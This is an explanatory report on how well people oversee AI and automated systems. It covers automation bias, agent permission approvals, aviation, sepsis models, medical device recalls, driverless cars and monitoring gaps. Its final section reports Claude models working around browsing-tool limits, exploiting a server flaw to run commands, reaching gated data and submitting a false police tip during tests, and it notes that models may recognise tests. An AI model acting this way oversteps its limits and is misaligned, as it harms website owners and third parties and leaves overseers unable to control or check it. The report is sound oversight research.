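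In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding people improved the results where they were better at the task than the AI, and made them worse where the AI was better. This supports Green's doubt about asking staff to check a system that predicts better than they do. It also suggests that the accountant's file should go to somebody who knows foreign diplomas.

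Studies of judges show how much overseers can differ. Kentucky required its judges to consider risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that releases rose slightly at first, but judges then drifted back towards their old habits. In a 2023 study of bail decisions, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

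### Loss of skill

An overseer also has to stay good at the task. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

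A drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance with so many patients. But the study was not randomized, so something else may have changed over the same period, such as the doctors' workload or the kind of patient they examined without the software. The study also did not show whether the doctors had lost skill or had become less attentive when the software was off. The difference matters to employers because an inattentive recruiter may recover in a day, while one who has read only high-ranked applications for two years may no longer recognize a promising low-ranked one.

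### When overseers do catch errors

The best-known contrary evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score for each family when deciding which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong without their knowledge. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. They reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

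The finding comes from real work that people did over many months and took seriously. They also had information separate from the score, since they knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's records. The finding does not show that they caught every wrong score or that their final decisions were right, but it is good evidence that people do not always defer to a score on a screen.

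People can also protect an AI agent from manipulation. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined web pages designed to manipulate their users, for example with hidden terms or defaults that favour the seller. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. But while supervising, they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

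### Approving what an AI agent asks to do

The largest body of data on everyday oversight comes from agents that write software. These agents may ask the user for permission before running a command or opening a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. A high rate is expected because most requests are harmless. But the company also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes for whole tasks. The same users seem to examine a single proposal with visible consequences more carefully than a command that follows dozens of others.

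Anthropic tested whether users catch dangerous requests by paying 1,053 testers to do coding work and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

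The testers would have added little to the automatic check. It missed 116 commands, and testers refused only six of those. If each command had needed approval from both, the share stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making the automatic check the default in its product. The testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than they would be with their own files. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to explain this way, because they had nothing to lose early in the session either. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

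In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of the 203 developers surveyed said they often approve at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, not significantly lower than among the rest. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The sample was not representative, and people may not judge their own habits accurately.

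Users miss errors partly because the requests they are asked to approve give them too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that the user's review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not tell the user enough. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

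One way to help people catch errors may be to ask for their approval less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants wrote rules for what an agent could do without asking, which cut the number of approval requests from 18 to about 11 per person. Each agent also attempted seven actions that went beyond its task. Under these rules, the 35 participants were asked about 199 of those actions and approved 133 (67%). In another group, an automatic reviewer sent all seven actions to each participant, and participants approved 46%.

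The two approval rates are not quite comparable because the rules had already blocked some of the easiest cases. But if all the overreaching actions are counted, 60% went ahead in the group with rules, still more than the 46% in the other group. Fewer requests did not make people more careful here. Participants may have felt that their own rules had already dealt with the danger.

Suppose an employer's AI hiring agent asks a recruiter to approve each of 1,990 rejections. This evidence suggests she would soon approve them by reflex. She would probably think harder about a single proposal to reject everyone ranked below 60, particularly if it included a sample of their applications.

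### Which remedies help

Article 14 of the AI Act expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but being aware of a risk does not seem to be enough. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how much people used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

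Explanations of an AI's output have helped people oversee it in some studies but not in others. Everyone who used AI in the European hiring experiment could see how each characteristic had affected the grade, yet they followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. Vaccaro's meta-analysis found no significant benefit from explanations on average. Wilson and colleagues cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, and others in which the effect depended on the type of explanation or the difficulty of the task. An explanation seems most useful when it contains something a person can check, such as a missing qualification.

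No study has cleanly tested whether training helps. In the American hiring experiment, half of the participants took an implicit association test before choosing applicants. This test measures how quickly people pair words or pictures, here racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that taking it first made a difference of 13%. But in the paper on the experiment, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, although the order of the tasks did affect choices overall, in a way that depended on the status of the job. The changes were towards choosing Black and Hispanic applicants more often for well-paid jobs and Asian applicants less often for low-paid ones. Taking a test about race just before the task may also have made participants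 guess what the study was about, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted until the next day.

The Pakistani doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, but errors in the advice still lowered their scores. The study had no comparison group of untrained doctors, so we can't tell whether the trained doctors would have done worse without the training.

More time seems to help people catch errors that they can see. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found in 2022 that people were less likely to agree with an AI system's wrong predictions when they had longer to think. Time would help less in the American experiment, because the applicants were equally qualified and reading for longer would not have revealed a mistake in any single choice.

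There is better evidence for having people decide before they see the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with designs that made participants think first, for example by giving their own answer before the AI's appeared. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. That is a practical problem because people find ways around software that annoys them. In hiring, a recruiter could record her own view of a sample of applications before seeing their scores, but she could hardly do this for all 2,000.

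The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' interviews asked for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Recruiters rarely get this for people they reject, so they are more likely to learn that they invited a weak applicant than that they missed a strong one. Such one-sided feedback could make them more reluctant to invite an applicant from the bottom of the list. Planted errors avoid this problem because the employer knows the right answer, but none of the experiments here measures how much recruiters would improve.

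A simpler remedy is to give overseers something concrete to inspect. Developers in Wu's survey who looked at a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve four risky types of action, including destructive commands. But they chose to look at the comparison, so they may just be more careful people. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 developers and a survey of 115, recommends that tools show more clearly what an action would do and whether the user could undo it. It also advises against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may only have been tired.

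### From the laboratory to work

The exact percentages from these experiments are the results least likely to hold at work. Researchers need enough mistakes to study, so a quarter of the suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong. In the hiring example, only about 1% of the low-ranked applications had a misread diploma. People are probably less alert when errors are that rare, so experiments may overstate how well overseers catch them. Experiments can also understate it, because participants usually can't telephone an applicant or ask a colleague, and nobody loses a job because of what they decide.

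The decline in attention over a long session seems more likely to carry over. Anthropic measured it under artificial conditions, but the 97% approval rate and the widespread use of settings that skip approval come from people doing their own work. Misplaced confidence probably carries over too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people programmed with an agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. They were often highly confident even when they missed these defects. Some made only general checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A recruiter who skims an application and finds nothing odd could be just as confident.

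In hiring especially, it is hard to prove afterwards that a recruiter was misled. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that there may be no agreed correct outcome to compare the decision with, and concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. A recruiter who confirmed 1,990 rejections may have trusted the tool too much or agreed with it on the merits. Planted errors can help distinguish the two where the tool gets a fact wrong, as with the diplomas. But a recruiter who corrects those errors may still accept the career-break penalty, because there the tool has read every fact correctly but weighted them wrongly.

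## What tests before release miss and what monitoring catches

Experiments can measure how often overseers catch errors, but not what happens when a regulator or company relies on those overseers for years. Aviation, medicine and driving have longer records, which include systems that passed their tests and then failed in ordinary use.

### Pilots as overseers of the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines plane of the same model crashed, killing all 157. Both accidents involved MCAS, flight control software that could push the plane's nose down by itself. MCAS was not AI, but its approval relied on a human overseer to notice and correct a fault.

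MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. On both flights this sensor read far too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. To stop it completely, they had to use two other switches that disconnected it from the motor it controlled.

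NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, says Boeing had considered this kind of fault. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise it, react immediately and follow a memorised procedure. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", the second-lowest of four grades, and the grade determined how strict the safety requirements were.

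Boeing tested the fault on pilots in a simulator, but it moved the tail surface directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. In a real plane, a faulty sensor also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall, and sets off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The crews in the accidents had to deal with several warnings at once, with no indication of which mattered most, rather than the one clear problem the simulator pilots had. On the Lion Air flight, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but not fully towards the end.

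The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States, accepted Boeing's analysis. The FAA's guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond correctly, so a reviewer who checked the analysis against it would have found nothing wrong. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board said that the crews' reactions had not matched what Boeing and the FAA expected.

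A better test before release could probably have prevented both crashes. Simulating the faulty sensor would have cost very little compared with designing an airliner, though fixing the problems it revealed might have cost much more.

Monitoring in use also offered chances to prevent the crashes. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault, used the right switches and landed safely. The captain reported three of the alerts to an engineer, and the plane flew again. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that told pilots to turn the two switches off and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew apparently did turn them off, but the plane was already badly out of balance, and the flight data suggest that the switches were on again shortly before the crash. The authorities had identified the danger in time, but their remedy again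 depended on pilots responding correctly under pressure. Grounding the planes would have prevented the second crash, at a heavy cost to airlines.

Both crashes happened on scheduled passenger flights, which Boeing had designed the plane for, so stricter limits on its use would not have helped. The provider of a hiring tool could make the same mistake as Boeing by testing how recruiters handle a single misread diploma in a quiet room, when at work they have 2,000 applications, a deadline and a manager asking for the shortlist.

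### A sepsis model that did worse in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not, was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

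In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors said Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the author considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also counted antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. That makes a model look accurate in a test without giving the doctor any new information. Epic's calculations were correct, so an auditor who checked only those would have missed both problems.

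Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it at four American health systems, after each had adjusted it to its own past patients. This time Epic's figures held up. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the four systems got 0.82 to 0.92, compared with only 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. But the results still differed considerably between sites.

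| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alarm threshold that catches 60% of the cases studied | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the study for lack of an early blood test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many patients whom a threshold of 14 catches. Even at the right threshold, about three-quarters or more of the flagged patients at every site did not develop sepsis, and such false alarms teach staff to ignore alerts. The model also cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before they had one (last row of the table). At Michigan, this left 70% of sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of those, or only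 about 42% of all cases.

The way researchers score a model also changes the result. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when the model was scored once per patient, but 0.62 when every prediction was scored separately. A nurse who responds to each alarm will find the model much less accurate than the first figure suggests. A certificate that gives only one of these figures could mislead the hospital even if the figure is correct.

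Hospitals used the model for its intended purpose, predicting sepsis in hospital patients, but those patients differ widely. The second version did better at the two health systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department than at Michigan and Oregon, where patients often had more complicated illnesses.

The best safeguard here is for a hospital to run the model silently on its own patients after the provider's tests and before any doctor sees an alarm. If 7% of stays involve sepsis, the hospital needs about 1,430 stays to collect 100 cases. If the model catches 60 of these, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 50% to 69%, which is precise enough to reject a bad model. This takes some staff time and delays use by perhaps a few weeks at a large hospital.

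Finding a fault does not ensure that anyone acts on it. In August 2025, four years after the first independent study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

### How soon companies recall medical AI

Researchers have matched the FDA's public list of authorised AI devices with recalls. A recall can mean a correction to the software as well as the removal of a product.

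*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 devices, some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the same procedure. That procedure does not require a company to test the device on patients first. The most common reason for a recall was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which a clinical test might reveal.

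Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices among 903 and found a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall. Half of the recalled devices were on sale for at least 15 months before recall, though a later update may have introduced some of the faults. In Lee and colleagues' data, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

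Companies recalled a smaller share of devices with a reported clinical study (13 of 505, or 2.6%) than of devices without one (17 of 218, or 7.8%). Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

The studies may not have caused the difference, because companies that run them may be more careful in other ways. When Ren and colleagues took other features of the devices into account, the gap shrank. For one typical kind of device, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. Some of the studies may also have been weak. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), only four of the 13 recalled devices with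 a clinical study came with details of the study's design.

Clinical testing before release probably prevents some recalls, but nobody knows how many. Companies never recalled 201 of the 218 devices released without a study, and if every device had needed one, patients would have waited longer for whichever of those 201 worked well. Lee and colleagues suggest giving some devices a temporary clearance that lapses unless the company supplies confirming data.

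Reports of usage problems, which include people not using the software as its maker expected, are a warning sign that a device may be recalled. Ren and colleagues found such reports for 31 devices. Companies recalled 12 of these (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%). The link was still strong after adjustment, but uncertain. Tests before release may miss such problems because the company usually chooses the participants and instructs them.

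### What reports of harm leave out

Regulators learn about many faults from adverse-event reports. Manufacturers must file one when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or when it malfunctions in a way that could contribute to one. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 such reports on AI devices in the FDA's database from 2010 to 2023.

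None of the reports included the location of the event. The date was missing from 32%, and 73% did not include whether the person reporting was a health professional. A model may fail at one hospital and work at another, so without the location an analyst cannot tell whether the software or local conditions caused the problem. Reports on other medical devices lacked the location almost as often (90%), but the other details were missing less often.

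Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but they were not necessarily the most dangerous. Their manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting, and the database does not record how often people used each device. A device with two reports from a thousand uses has ten times the report rate of one with 200 reports from a million uses.

The stated outcome can also mislead. The database contained two deaths, but according to the reports, the device caused neither. In another case, a heart test wrongly gave a patient a negative result, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The company traced the error to an analyst who worked with the software, not to the software. The database has no systematic way to record whether an error came from the software or from the person working with it, a distinction that matters greatly for human oversight.

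The most serious gap is in catching errors that no single case reveals. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 have it. A doctor who sees one of these patients turn out healthy can't call the prediction wrong, because an 80% chance allows for that. Only someone who looks at all 100 cases will see that the device is badly miscalibrated. The hiring tool's career-break penalty is the same kind of fault, and waiting for complaints would never reveal it.

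Other regulators have similar trouble. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* (2026) found that the codes used to classify medical devices do not identify AI, and that the detail in reports varied widely between countries and between individual reports. In Ren and colleagues' data, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in the FDA's database or in safety notices from 18 European countries.

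Manufacturers and hospitals would have to spend some time on better reports. Babic and colleagues propose quarterly updates on changes in a device's data and the conditions of its use, which would help reveal faults of this kind. Hospitals could do part of the work by comparing predictions with outcomes.

### Crash reports on automated driving

For automated driving, the closest thing to an intended purpose is the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance.

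The crash reports have some of the same gaps as those on medical devices. They do not include the total distance driven, so a company with more crashes may just have more cars on the road. Under the original order, a company could also ask NHTSA to keep confidential whether the car was within its design conditions when it crashed. The public then could not tell a failure in normal use from a failure outside it.

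In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about six metres. It was driving where California had allowed it to drive. A test that included a person trapped under the car might have exposed the fault, but the developer would have had to think of that case first. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, which protected other pedestrians. Monitoring that depends on a company's own reports can miss what the company leaves out. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

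Tesla's Autopilot is an example of a system used outside the conditions it was designed for. It assists a driver, who must keep watching the road. An NHTSA investigation that closed in April 2024 found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. Tesla had by then recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to drivers, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether this was enough. Tesla could have reduced the danger before release by making the system check more strictly that drivers were paying attention and refuse to steer on roads it was not designed for. These changes would have made the product less convenient. The crashes suggest that an instruction in the manual, though much easier to provide, is much less effective.

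### Claude on real websites

Tests can do harm when a system acts in the real world. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out.

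The website had marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Detecting and reporting the incident had taken 81 days. The police then found the tip in the website's records, but without Anthropic's message they would have had no reason to look. In those 81 days, a detective who had received the tip and taken it seriously could have wasted a lot of work and perhaps questioned an innocent person.

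Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of unwanted behaviour during tests and internal use. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. Outsiders cannot easily check that claim because Anthropic did not name most of the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

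The incidents differ in how far the model departed from its intended use. Anthropic calls most of them "persistence", meaning that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which nobody intended. In the Philadelphia incident, however, the model more or less followed its instructions. The testers wanted it to perform tasks on random webpages, and apparently nothing prevented it from choosing a form on which a false answer could do harm. As with the office agent that clears an inbox by rejecting applicants, the trouble began with an instruction that was too broad.

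The testers could easily have prevented the false tip by using copies of websites, or by letting the model fill in forms but not send them. Checking the records of each test within a day or two would have let Anthropic warn the police in July, though it would not have stopped the tip. Someone would have had to read those records or build software to flag every form the model sent, which is a small expense for a company of Anthropic's size.

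Anthropic chose a broader remedy. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely and has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting off access protects the owners of real websites, but Anthropic will now learn less from the tests about how Claude behaves on those sites.

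It may also make the tests easier for models to recognise, and results before release are harder to interpret when models recognise the tests. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues treat checks before deployment, monitoring during operation and the investigation of incidents as three separate parts of overseeing advanced AI. If checks before deployment become less informative, a developer has to rely more on the other two, and 81 days is too long for an agent that can send thousands of forms in an afternoon.
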